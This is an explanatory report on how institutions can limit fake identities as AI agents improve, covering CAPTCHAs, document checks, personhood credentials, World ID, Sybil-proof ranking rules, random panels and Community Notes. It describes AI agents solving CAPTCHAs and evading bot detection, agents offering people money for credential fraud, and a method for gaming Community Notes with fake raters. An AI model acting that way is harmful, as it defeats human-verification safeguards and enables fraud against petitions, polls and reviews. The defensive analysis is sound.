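Institutions turn to identity checks, such as FiftyPlusOne's plan to meet new pollsters by video, when they can learn nothing from the text itself. Some checks test an ability, such as reading distorted letters, and become weaker as models improve. Others test whether a newcomer has something that is hard to get twice, such as a phone number, a passport or a face. Models help attackers much less with these checks, but attackers can often pay real people to lend them theirs.

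### Emails, puzzles and phone codes

The cheapest check is a confirmation email, which stops few attackers because one person can have any number of inboxes. Language models have made little difference, because passing this check already cost almost nothing. The check is mainly useful for alerting people whose email addresses a forger has used, as in New Mexico.

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea behind CAPTCHA puzzles as economic. A puzzle should be easy for a person but hard enough for software that registering accounts at machine speed becomes expensive. Designers began with distorted text, moved to picture grids when software could read the text, and later moved to small logic games.

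The logic games have now failed too. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved one older type of puzzle every time. They solved "Bingo", in which the player swaps two cells to complete a line, in 80 to 90 percent of attempts. An agent takes a screenshot, writes the grid out as text, lists the possible swaps and clicks two cells. It rarely goes wrong because it can check each step before taking the next.

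The same researchers designed 27 new types of puzzle that are harder to break into parts. Some require dragging objects, and others depend on movement that no single screenshot shows. People solved nearly all of them, while leading agents solved fewer than 10 percent on the first attempt. Extra reasoning rarely helped the agents. In a jigsaw-like puzzle, one agent clicked "submit" without dragging any pieces.

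Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The table gives the success rates of the best three. In the last column, an answer counted only if the record of clicks and drags showed that the agent had worked through the puzzle.

| Model | Plain puzzles | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
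| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the harder puzzles cover five of the ten kinds and the process check covers eight. But on the eight kinds in the process check, Claude scored 88 percent when only the answer counted, so it was much worse at behaving like a person than at solving the puzzles.

Even a low success rate is a weak defence if a site allows several tries. An agent that passes with probability p gets through within k independent tries with probability

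1 − (1 − p)^k

A machine that passes a check 24 percent of the time has about a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. With a 5 percent success rate, the chance is still about 23 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore want machines' success rate to be close to zero.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the evidence on them is mixed. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that was trying to pick the odd shape out of a set and changed its choice so often that the puzzle expired. He had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA game by the designer Neal Agarwal. One of Schneier's readers, who mentioned years of work in biology, could not get past the level that asked for vegetables. The game is a joke, but a puzzle hard enough to stop the best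 agents may also stop many people.

When software can't solve a puzzle, an attacker can pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve it (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, 2024). Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve would therefore add less than a cent to the cost of each identity. That may deter someone who sends millions of worthless requests, but not someone who wants 36 reviews.

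A phone code proves that someone could receive a text message at a certain number once. Numbers are cheap to rent for most platforms, as the prices given earlier show, but language models cannot create them. A phone code is still the strongest of the three checks in this group, which is why X requires a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts.

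### Devices and payment cards

Websites also run checks in the background, using the same signals as surveys, such as typing and mouse movement, to block or challenge visitors who look automated. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five such products, including Roundtable's own, and found significant differences in how well they detected agents. Fortune (2026) notes that these systems can measure only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern. Agents that imitate people well aren't counted, so a site can't tell from its own figures how many it has missed. Adler and colleagues expected agents to stand out at first and to blend in as they improved.

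In April 2026 Google announced Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to reCAPTCHA that can ask a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Google Cloud calls the scan strong evidence that "a unique human is present" and says it ruins the business model of large attackers. But the scan only shows that a phone with approved software is present. The cost to an attacker depends on how many accounts one phone can confirm. A $60 phone adds 60 cents per account if it confirms 100 accounts, and $60 if it confirms only one.

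Google describes the phone check as experimental on its help page and offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. Those puzzles let people without a suitable phone use the site, but they also make the check no stronger than a CAPTCHA.

A payment card proves that a bank or card company has accepted someone as a customer. Many sites check only that the card is valid, without charging it, and virtual card numbers defeat that check. Charging the card works better. Elon Musk gave fake accounts as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions on Twitter. A $5 fee would cost a campaign with 2,000 fake accounts $10,000, however good its language model. Adler and colleagues object that fees burden poorer users most and fail to stop fraud that earns more than the fee, much as Friedman and Resnick found in their model of newcomers.

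### Identity documents and selfies

Banks and some websites ask for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or live video, which together are meant to prove that a named person exists and is now in front of the camera. Adler and colleagues describe several ways this fails. Image generators can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding what looks like a driving licence. Some criminals buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Even the better American services that check licence details don't compare the face with the official photograph. People have already faked convincing video calls with executives and politicians, so FiftyPlusOne's calls won't be conclusive either.

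Better models weaken photo ID checks because the site receives only an image of the document. The check is more reliable when the institution can consult the official record, as European authorities do with petition signatures. The check also collects a name, a date of birth and a face, none of which a site needs if it only counts people.

Survey firms have relied on document checks more than most institutions. A week after Westwood's study appeared, CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* reported that the company had reviewed 300 million surveys in a year without confirming any autonomous AI agents. Its panel, Connect, requires a government document and a matching selfie. The company acknowledges that an agent could get in with a stolen identity or a compromised account, but thinks this would be hard to do on a large scale. It also catches people with several accounts every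 day, though that finding covers all its platforms, not just Connect.

That count excludes undetected agents, and Zhang and colleagues later found respondents who failed their checks for AI on both CloudResearch and Prolific, which verifies identity documents. Bradley adds that a good-quality respondent cost $8.26 on directly managed panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Panels that check documents also screen and monitor their members in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the document checks. A document check at sign-up also cannot show who is using the account a year later.

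### How a personhood credential works

A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues, 32 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, call a tool for this a personhood credential. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that the holder be able to use it on many sites in a way that neither the issuer nor the sites can link, even if they work together.

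The paper does not prescribe a design, but a common one works like this:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, which might be a government, a company or a charity. The issuer checks that she is real, using something that happened offline, such as a visit or a passport. It then checks that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, s, and sends the issuer a scrambled version from which nobody can recover s. The issuer adds the scrambled version to a list of valid credentials.
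3. When she joins a site, the phone combines s with the site's name and runs the result through a one-way function, which always turns the same input into the same output but cannot be run backwards. The output, tag = H(s, site), becomes her pseudonym there.
4. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical argument that convinces the site of a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the tag comes from a secret behind some credential on the list.

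If she tries to join the same site again, her phone produces the same tag and the site turns her away. A different site gets a different tag, and nobody without s can match the two. A site can allow three accounts per person by adding a number from 1 to 3 to the input. If it bans someone, it blocks that person's tags, and a new email account doesn't get around the ban.

This is close to the trusted intermediary that Friedman and Resnick wanted, and the issuer is the kind of authority Douceur found necessary.

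The scheme depends on AI systems being unable to appear in person as a human being or forge the mathematical proofs, and in 2024 they could do neither. A better language model would not help with either. But the proofs are safe only while no person or machine can quickly solve certain hard mathematical problems, so an issuer needs a way to replace its cryptography if that changes. A passport is good evidence only if the issuer can check the physical document, since a photo of it has the same problems as the selfie check.

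Recognising people who try to enrol again is hard, especially with biometrics, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two different people falsely match with probability f, and N people have enrolled, the probability of wrongly rejecting a genuine newcomer as a duplicate is about f × N. With 18 million people enrolled, f must be below one in 18 billion to keep wrongful rejections under one in a thousand. The issuer also can't delete everything it collects, because it needs something from each enrolment to compare with later ones.

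Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. This loosens the limit, because a site that accepts five issuers may see one person as five. The seller who wrote thirty reviews of his own kettle would need the credentials of only six people if each had enrolled with all five issuers, compared with thirty people if there were a single issuer.

### World ID and the European wallet

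The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Three of the personhood paper's authors worked at OpenAI, though the paper endorses no particular system. To get a full credential, a person visits an Orb, a spherical camera that scans their irises. According to *Prevent Double Human*, signumgc's account of a public event, the Orb sends the data to the visitor's phone and then deletes its own copy, and nobody asks for a name.

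World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of the 26.1 million accounts in April 2025 belonged to people who had visited an Orb. A year later, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put that number at 17.9 million, about 1.1 million of them in North America. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of the more than 39 million people who had joined by July 2026. At the previous year's pace, the number verified would have passed 19 million by then, so growth seems to have slowed.

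Eighteen million people is about one in 450 worldwide, and a site that admitted only them would lose nearly all its users, so companies have mostly adopted World ID as an option. Axios reports that Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States, where users can show that a real person is behind a profile. World was also offering musicians a tool to reserve concert tickets for verified people, and working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a human had approved an AI system's action. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World also had tools for banks by October. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes an app that manages three types of proof, the strongest of which still requires an Orb.

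Since March 2026, a verified person has also been able to delegate a World ID to AI agents. This need not affect a count of people, because the person and all her agents can still share one vote or one account. But it matters a great deal to survey researchers, because a personhood credential shows how many people are behind a set of answers without showing whether they came up with the answers themselves.

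A European Union regulation in force since May 2024 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials (European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*). The deadline is 24 December 2026. Early in 2026 no country had deployed or certified a wallet, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted that spring in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

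By June, the unofficial tracker *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity* listed four countries as live, five as piloting, fourteen as committed and four as behind, but it did not count users. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* describes live or advanced pilot wallets in France, Italy and Austria, and delays or partial functions in Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Malta. Latvia's ministry, VARAM, planned a first version of its wallet for December, with identification and electronic signatures.

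Using the wallet is voluntary, and people may keep other electronic identification, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Very large online platforms are expected to have to accept it from late 2027 where they require strong authentication. A government wallet could reach far more people than the Orbs have, because the state has already checked its citizens' identities. But it is built to prove who someone is, and it would limit fake accounts on an anonymous site only if it limited each person to a fixed number of pseudonyms there.

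### Renting a real person

A credential proves that somebody enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. An attacker who can't enroll fake people can still pay real ones to lend their credentials, so a fake identity costs whatever those people charge. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if one credential can open many accounts, with people verifying accounts and handing them over to AI-powered users.

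Markets for accounts and reviews already exist. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022. Litman and his colleagues found people renting out survey accounts. The Facebook groups that supplied reviewers to Amazon sellers are the clearest case, because the reviewers were real customers with real accounts, and a personhood check at Amazon would not have stopped them.

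AI agents offered people a median of $13 for fraud involving accounts and credentials, which gives a rough price for one person's credentials. Adding that price would raise the cost of a fake letter through a comment form from 20 cents to $13.20, so $1,000 would buy 75 letters instead of 5,000. The UK campaign that was 2,000 names short of a debate would pay $26,400 instead of $400. In an opinion poll where 52 fake responses could change who was ahead, the credentials would cost only $676. Limits per person therefore protect institutions that count thousands of voices much better than those that count dozens.

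The $13 covers one person's credential, which a renter can use once on each of 20 sites, bringing the price down to 65 cents per fake account. Each site sees a different pseudonym, which protects honest holders' privacy but also hides people who lend their credentials. The sites can't link the accounts, and the issuer can't notice that a thousand credentials are being used from one building.

Issuers can make a credential expire, or periodically require the holder to show their passport or repeat an eye scan. Someone who buys access to a credential then has to keep paying the original holder, who has to remain available for the checks. These measures also make more work for every honest holder.

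A regular user of a site who lends out her only account there loses her own access and risks a ban. Someone who has never heard of the site loses nothing, so an attacker will look for people like that first. A credential that works worldwide gives him the most people to choose from, while a national one limits him to residents of the country, which makes it better suited to petitions and public comment periods.

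Renting identities also creates witnesses, a risk that the student who invented his commenters in 2017 did not face. If each lender has an independent one in a thousand chance of reporting the scheme, a campaign that needs 2,000 lenders has an 86 percent chance of being reported at least once.

The same limit does not stop a dishonest issuer from inventing as many people as it likes. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits. One simple test would compare the number of credentials with the number of people who could hold them, as was done to expose the fake petition signatures from Vatican City, but a careful issuer could pass by keeping the first number below the second.

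### Exclusion, surveillance and anonymous speech

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees often struggle to keep theirs. An iris scan requires no document, but the person needs an Orb nearby. CyberInsider reports that, according to critics, Google's phone check also shuts out a smaller group, people who use privacy-focused versions of Android, although they can get in by solving a puzzle if the site offers one.

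Adler and colleagues reply that sites can make credentials optional, that several issuers can serve people in different circumstances, and that credentials might open digital services to many of the 3.3 billion people who have no digital identity. They also expect that without credentials, distrust of strangers will grow and hurt some groups more than others. The reply is convincing for a dating app that puts a badge on verified profiles, but weaker for a public comment file, because once officials start to discount letters without a credential, people who can't get one are in practice excluded.

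The surveillance objection is partly about how existing systems work. The design described above can stop both the issuer and the sites from tracking a holder, but only if the people who write the rules choose to use it. Even then, a browser reveals a lot about its user, a dishonest site could trick people into uploading documents by pretending their credential needs renewing, and a government could demand records. Several countries have placed legal restrictions on World over its data collection, though authorities later lifted some of them. In Europe, the privacy groups EDRi and epicenter.works say that the draft rules for the wallet weaken the protections against tracing and the right to use pseudonyms that the original law promised. According to GDPR Local, they also object to compulsory face checks that were not in the law.

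Issuers would gain a new kind of power, because they could refuse a site or a person, and a hostile government could stop critics from obtaining credentials at all. Commercial issuers also have their own interests, and Adler and colleagues warn that links to cryptocurrency tokens, which World has, complicate an issuer's relationship with credential holders. If people enrol mainly to receive tokens, some will presumably lend their credentials for money too. Axios quotes analysts who call World's programme "problematic on many levels", and Biometric Update reports a digital rights activist's view that its growth in Latin America rests on dubious grounds. Having more issuers reduces each one's power but lets each person count several times.

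Anonymous speech is the hardest of these matters to settle. The US Supreme Court has called it "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". A personhood credential does not reveal a name, so in principle a dissident can use one. But people who fear that their words can be traced may stay silent, whether or not the fear is justified. Bans also become more serious, because someone whom a site suspends by mistake can't open a new account.

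Adler and colleagues argue that the alternative to credentials may be worse, because institutions that are overwhelmed by fake people and have no private way to count real ones may demand legal names. China's authorities had proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities. The argument is strong where a site would otherwise want a passport scan, as survey panels already do, but much weaker for a government comment form that has never asked for any proof, because a credential would add a new condition on speaking to the government.

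## Can votes and opinions be counted so that extra identities do not help?

Credentials limit how many identities one person can have, but every honest person then has to get a credential. An institution can instead change how it counts, so that extra identities help an attacker less. A counting rule is Sybil-proof if an attacker gains nothing by adding fake identities. One vote per account is far from Sybil-proof, since each fake account adds a full vote.

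### Rules that treat everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that score people by who endorses whom. They proved that no such rule can be Sybil-proof if it treats all participants alike, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on whose names appear in it.

In a network of four people, Ann and Bob both endorse Cal, and nobody endorses Mallory, so Cal ranks above her. Mallory then opens two accounts, Ann2 and Bob2, and has both endorse her. Swapping Ann with Ann2, Bob with Bob2 and Cal with Mallory would now leave the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a rule based only on that pattern has to give Mallory the same score as Cal, even though nobody else has endorsed her. A third fake account endorsing her would put her ahead under any such rule that rewards an extra endorser.

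The method works on larger networks because an attacker can copy as much of the pattern as she likes. But according to Loiseau (2016), in *Incentives in online systems II*, the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, is a well-known example. It scores a page by how often an imaginary surfer who follows links at random lands on it. At each step, the surfer typically has a 15 percent chance of jumping to a random page instead. Suppose a page's owner creates one extra page and links the two only to each other. A surfer who arrives at the original page will be back two steps later with probability 0.85², or about 72 percent. Each arrival therefore produces, on average, about 3.6 visits to the original page (1/(1 − 0.85²)) instead of little more than one. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations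 Using Hitting Time*, put the usual gain at three to four times.

Hopcroft and Sheldon's alternative scores a page by the chance that the surfer reaches it before the next jump, so repeat visits don't help. Fakes can then help only when a jump lands on one of them, which happens about once in a thousand jumps if there are a million genuine pages and 1,000 fakes. They consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strict and aim to limit an attacker's gain instead of eliminating it. This kind of limit protects a large network much better than a small one, and only while a million fakes are too expensive to create.

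### Starting from someone trusted

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some rules that treat participants differently are Sybil-proof. Such a rule starts from a person the institution already trusts, such as Tess, a long-standing moderator. Suppose Tess trusts Ann with 3 points and Mallory with 1, and Ann trusts Cal with 2. The max-flow rule treats each endorsement as a pipe as wide as its number of points, and scores each person by the most that could flow to them from Tess. Cal scores 2 and Mallory scores 1. If Mallory opens 100 accounts and gives each 50 points, none can score more than 1, because everything that reaches them has to pass through the one-point pipe from Tess to Mallory.

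However, each of the 100 fakes scores 1. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out that fakes can gain a great deal together even if none of them outranks the attacker. If the institution gave a vote to everyone with a score of 1, Mallory would have 101 votes. To prevent this, the institution has to divide the flow among all voters at once, so that Mallory and her fakes share a single vote.

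An attacker can also exploit max-flow without fake identities. Suppose Dan receives one point through Mallory and half a point through Ann, and so ranks above Mallory. If Mallory stops endorsing him, he drops to half a point and she overtakes him. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as failing a stricter test, which requires that an attacker cannot rise in the ranking, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as passing. A rule called PathRank, which ranks people by the shortest chain of endorsements from Tess, passes both tests because anyone whose shortest chain runs through Mallory already ranks below her.

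These rules need somebody to choose Tess, which brings back the authority that Douceur found necessary. Even honest people score nothing if no chain of endorsements leads from Tess to them. That is a serious fault in a public consultation, but a shopper may accept it because she can start from her own experience.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a marketplace where AI agents buy online services from strangers. Its rule finds other buyers who pay the same sellers as a given buyer, then traces where else those buyers spend money. Payments between an attacker's own accounts cost only transaction fees, but to influence a rating, the fake buyers must also spend real money at genuine sellers. This goes further than a verified-purchase label, which attackers can defeat with refunds.

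The researchers used records of 66 million payments and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent under a standard rule that recommends whatever similar buyers use. The new rule's top suggestion correctly predicted the next new seller for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent for predictions based on popularity. But the protection is limited by the buyer's own spending. The average buyer in the records spent about $37 in five months, and 20 percent of that is about $7.50. A new buyer has no past payments.

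### Fakes with real friends

Social networks have far more data on who knows whom, and many proposed defences use it. These defences assume that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts but can persuade few real people to befriend them. The fakes then form a cluster with few links to everyone else, and software can look for such clusters.

*SoK*, a review of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, found that fakes sometimes do have few links to real users, as the defences assume. The Spanish network Tuenti found large clusters of fakes with few outside links. On the Chinese network RenRen, however, the fakes had many links to real users and hardly any to each other. The researchers simulated the RenRen pattern on a map of Facebook friendships and measured how often each of five defences trusted a random real user more than a random fake. The results ranged from 34 to 49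 percent, all worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Real people also don't fit the assumption, because they live in close communities that are only loosely connected to one another, so a small town or a language minority can look like a cluster of fakes. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend that the software only give each user a list of accounts that are probably genuine because they are close to that user, and make no judgment about the rest.

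Cruder checks worked better on RenRen. Fakes there had few friends who knew each other, and strangers rejected most of their friend requests. A rule based on these two signs caught more than 98 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of real users. An attacker can raise the fakes' acceptance rate by having them accept each other's requests. But if strangers accept one request in ten, a fake needs about eight fake friends for every real one to get half its requests accepted, which pushes the fakes back into a cluster. The two checks are therefore stronger together. Language models probably weaken both, because people are more likely to befriend a fake that chats convincingly.

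### Letting the institution choose the voices

Petitions and comment forms let anyone take part, including an attacker with 1,000 email accounts. Researchers choose at random whom to invite to a probability panel, and nobody can join by signing up, so the extra accounts don't help.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey from late August 2026. To recruit its panel, Pew draws addresses from a US Postal Service file, sends a letter with a small advance payment, and asks for the adult in each household with the next birthday. Of the 5,602 panel members invited to this survey, 5,166 answered, for a margin of error of 1.6 points. Each received $5 to $20, with more for people from hard-to-reach groups. The rewards alone must have cost about $26,000 to $103,000, whereas FiftyPlusOne paid $900 for its whole opt-in poll.

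The 92 percent response rate covers only people already on the panel. Of every 1,000 people Pew approached, about 120 answered the recruitment survey, 89 agreed to join, 36 were still active in August, and 33 took part. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on age, education, party, past vote and other traits, but this can't correct for differences Pew doesn't measure. Some groups are also small. Only 252 respondents were born in 2001 or later, and the margin of error for them is 7.5 points.

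A low response rate makes an attack easier, as it does on an opt-in panel. Suppose an attacker wants 3.25 percent of respondents to be fake, the same share as 52 in a poll of 1,600. If everyone answered, he would need to control about one address in 31. But only about 3 percent of genuine people answer, and all of the attacker's fake respondents would, so he needs only one address in 900. In a country with some 130 million households, that is still more than 140,000 addresses, and he would have to collect the post from all of them.

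Random selection, like a personhood credential, ensures that each respondent is a separate person but not that the person writes the answers. About half of US adults use chatbots, and 4,997 of Pew's 5,166 respondents answered online. Pew removed three people after checking for signs such as leaving many questions blank or always choosing the first option, but a chatbot would be unlikely to show those signs. A panel member who has a chatbot answer the survey still counts only once, so the practice does much less damage than a Sybil attack. But if many members use similar models, their answers will share the models' biases, and the sample will contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

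Delegating survey answers is less convenient on paper. In Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)*, 55 percent of the 5,511 respondents answered on paper or by phone. The survey had a 30 percent response rate but took from the end of January to the middle of June.

Other institutions could use random selection too. A shop could invite a random tenth of a product's buyers to review it. A seller who secretly bought 36 of 1,000 units would expect about four invitations. The seller would have more influence if most genuine customers ignored their invitations, for the same reason as in Pew's panel.

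### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the software checks for approval from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. A large number of helpful ratings is not enough for a note to appear. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

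X's software models each rating as

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n measures how helpful the note is in general. The software also uses past ratings to place each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a scale that mostly matches political left and right. If a thousand people on one side love a note, the model attributes their ratings to the match between f_u and f_n, and i_n stays low. A note normally appears only if i_n exceeds 0.40, so it needs support that a shared viewpoint cannot explain. In data from January 2025, 7.9 percent of 1.85 million notes had reached that status.

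Simply adding fake accounts fails against this rule, but an attacker can also fake the disagreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts that first rate old notes to look like political opponents, then all approve the same target. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes ended up spread across much of the scale. The study used only published data and did not manipulate any live notes.

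They then calculated how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7 percent of the notes that scored below the median. The figure is 7 percent if the fake raters can take only the positions reached in the simulation. Among all notes below the threshold, including near misses, fewer than ten ratings were enough for 27 to 32 percent. They were never enough for a note that the system had already scored as unhelpful.

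The estimated cost is $30.50 per note, made up of $30 for ten accounts, each with a $3 mobile plan for a month, and 50 cents for the clicking. Accounts make up nearly all of the cost, in line with the additive cost model for fake identities, and language models hardly matter because a rating contains no text. An account costs much more here than the ten cents for confirming an ordinary X account by phone, because X accepts only phone numbers from trusted carriers for Community Notes. An attacker could use the same accounts on many notes, but X looks for groups that keep rating the same notes together.

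The calculation also revealed a flaw in the formula that can let a vote against a note improve its score. The software in effect draws a line through the ratings, from one end of the political scale to the other, and i_n is the line's height in the middle. If all the existing raters are on one side and approve of the note, a "not helpful" vote from someone further out on that side can tilt the line and raise i_n.

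Selvam and colleagues consider several fixes. Stricter account checks would raise the attacker's largest cost but exclude some legitimate contributors. A higher threshold or a minimum number of ratings would delay good notes when speed matters most. Placing people on several scales instead of one might lead the software to reward agreement between people who differ only in their sense of humour.

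They prefer random selection. If only a random 1 percent of contributors could rate a given note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them chosen, at a cost of about $3,000. X has introduced a milder version, in which everyone can still rate any note but the software recalculates the score using only ratings that X requested. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not appear. As described, this stops fake accounts from promoting a bad note but doesn't restore a good one that they have voted down by the same method.

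The estimates leave out X's other safeguards and the genuine users who would rate a bad note once it appeared, so a real attack would probably cost more. But they could instead be too high, because the researchers did not search for the cheapest combination of ratings. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but have an interest in its reputation.

Bridging learns people's views from their past ratings, so it needs people who rate many things and can't work for a one-off petition or comment file. It also hides accurate notes that only one side accepts.

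### Deposits and fees

An institution can charge for each identity. With a refundable deposit of d, an attacker with n fakes has to tie up n × d until the money comes back. If money costs him a rate r per year and the institution holds it for t years, the deposits cost him n × d × r × t. If the institution also keeps the deposits of a share q of the fakes because it catches them, the attack stops being worthwhile when

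n × (c + d × (r × t + q)) > V

where c is the other cost per identity and V is what the attack is worth to him.

Suppose the UK campaign is 2,000 names short of a debate, c is 20 cents, and the debate is worth $20,000 to the attacker. The institution holds deposits for six months, and everyone's cost of capital is 8 percent a year. Where the institution keeps some deposits, a later audit exposes half of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine signers.

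| Charge per name | Amount that removes the profit | Cost to each honest signer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee, never returned | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| Deposit, always returned | $245 | $9.80 |
| Deposit, kept if the audit flags the name | $18.15 | $0.91 |

With a deposit of $245, the attacker ties up $490,000, which costs him $19,600 in interest. If the deposit is always returned, it costs an honest signer as much as it costs the attacker per fake, so it separates the two no better than a fee does. It does better only if the attacker risks losing it, which requires an audit that can identify fakes. Even then, the 98,000 honest signers together pay about $89,000 to prevent an attack worth $20,000.

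The burden is also uneven, as it is with fees. Someone without savings may have to borrow at far more than 8 percent or not sign at all, and someone without a bank account or card may have no way to pay. A well-funded attacker usually borrows at a lower rate. This is a bigger problem for petitions and public comments, where people have a right to take part, than for a marketplace, where sellers expect to invest money.

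Some systems weight votes by money instead of counting people. On Steemit, a social network built on a blockchain, votes carry more weight the more currency the voter holds. Splitting $100 among 100 accounts does not increase its total weight, so fake accounts gain nothing, but Prost objects that people can buy influence. His own design for scientific publishing ranks authors by the weakest of several signals, so inflating one of them is of little use. In simulations, this pushed networks of fake identities down the ranking, but the ranking of honest authors also matched the quality of their work less closely.

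### Weighing reasons instead of numbers

An institution can also judge each argument once, however many people make it, so an extra identity that repeats a point adds nothing. US agencies already have to treat significant objections in much this way.

Discounting extra identities works best with evidence that others can check. Xia and Wang's *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) considers AI agents whose results a program verifies. A verified record has the same weight whichever participant passes it on, so having more participants vouch for it adds nothing. But the evidence also has to be relevant to the task being assigned. When success at one task counted towards a related one, an attacker with a record only in an easy task could take over work it had never done.

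Attackers would then have more reason to invent facts than to invent people. A language model can write a plausible false study about as easily as a letter, and checking the study takes an expert's time. In Prost's design, reviewers lose reputation if evidence contradicts their assessments. But in his simulations, the system could seldom settle a criticism because the evidence it needed was rarely available.

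Judging each argument once also discards information when many people really do agree. Suppose a city plans to cut a bus route and 10,000 people write that they need it to get to work. Ten people could make the same argument, but the harm to 10,000 is a thousand times greater. The number of people who agree matters for questions of fact too. In the earlier kettle example, a shopper who treated ten independent favourable reviews as one opinion would only double the odds that the kettle is good, instead of multiplying them by 1,024.

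A random sample can be used to estimate the number if the group is large enough. If the 10,000 passengers live in a city of 200,000 people, a sample of 1,000 residents will include about 50 of them. In a region of 17 million, the population covered by Southern California's air regulator, the same sample would include fewer than one on average. To count a small group with a lot at stake, officials have to audit the people who wrote, as that regulator tried to do.
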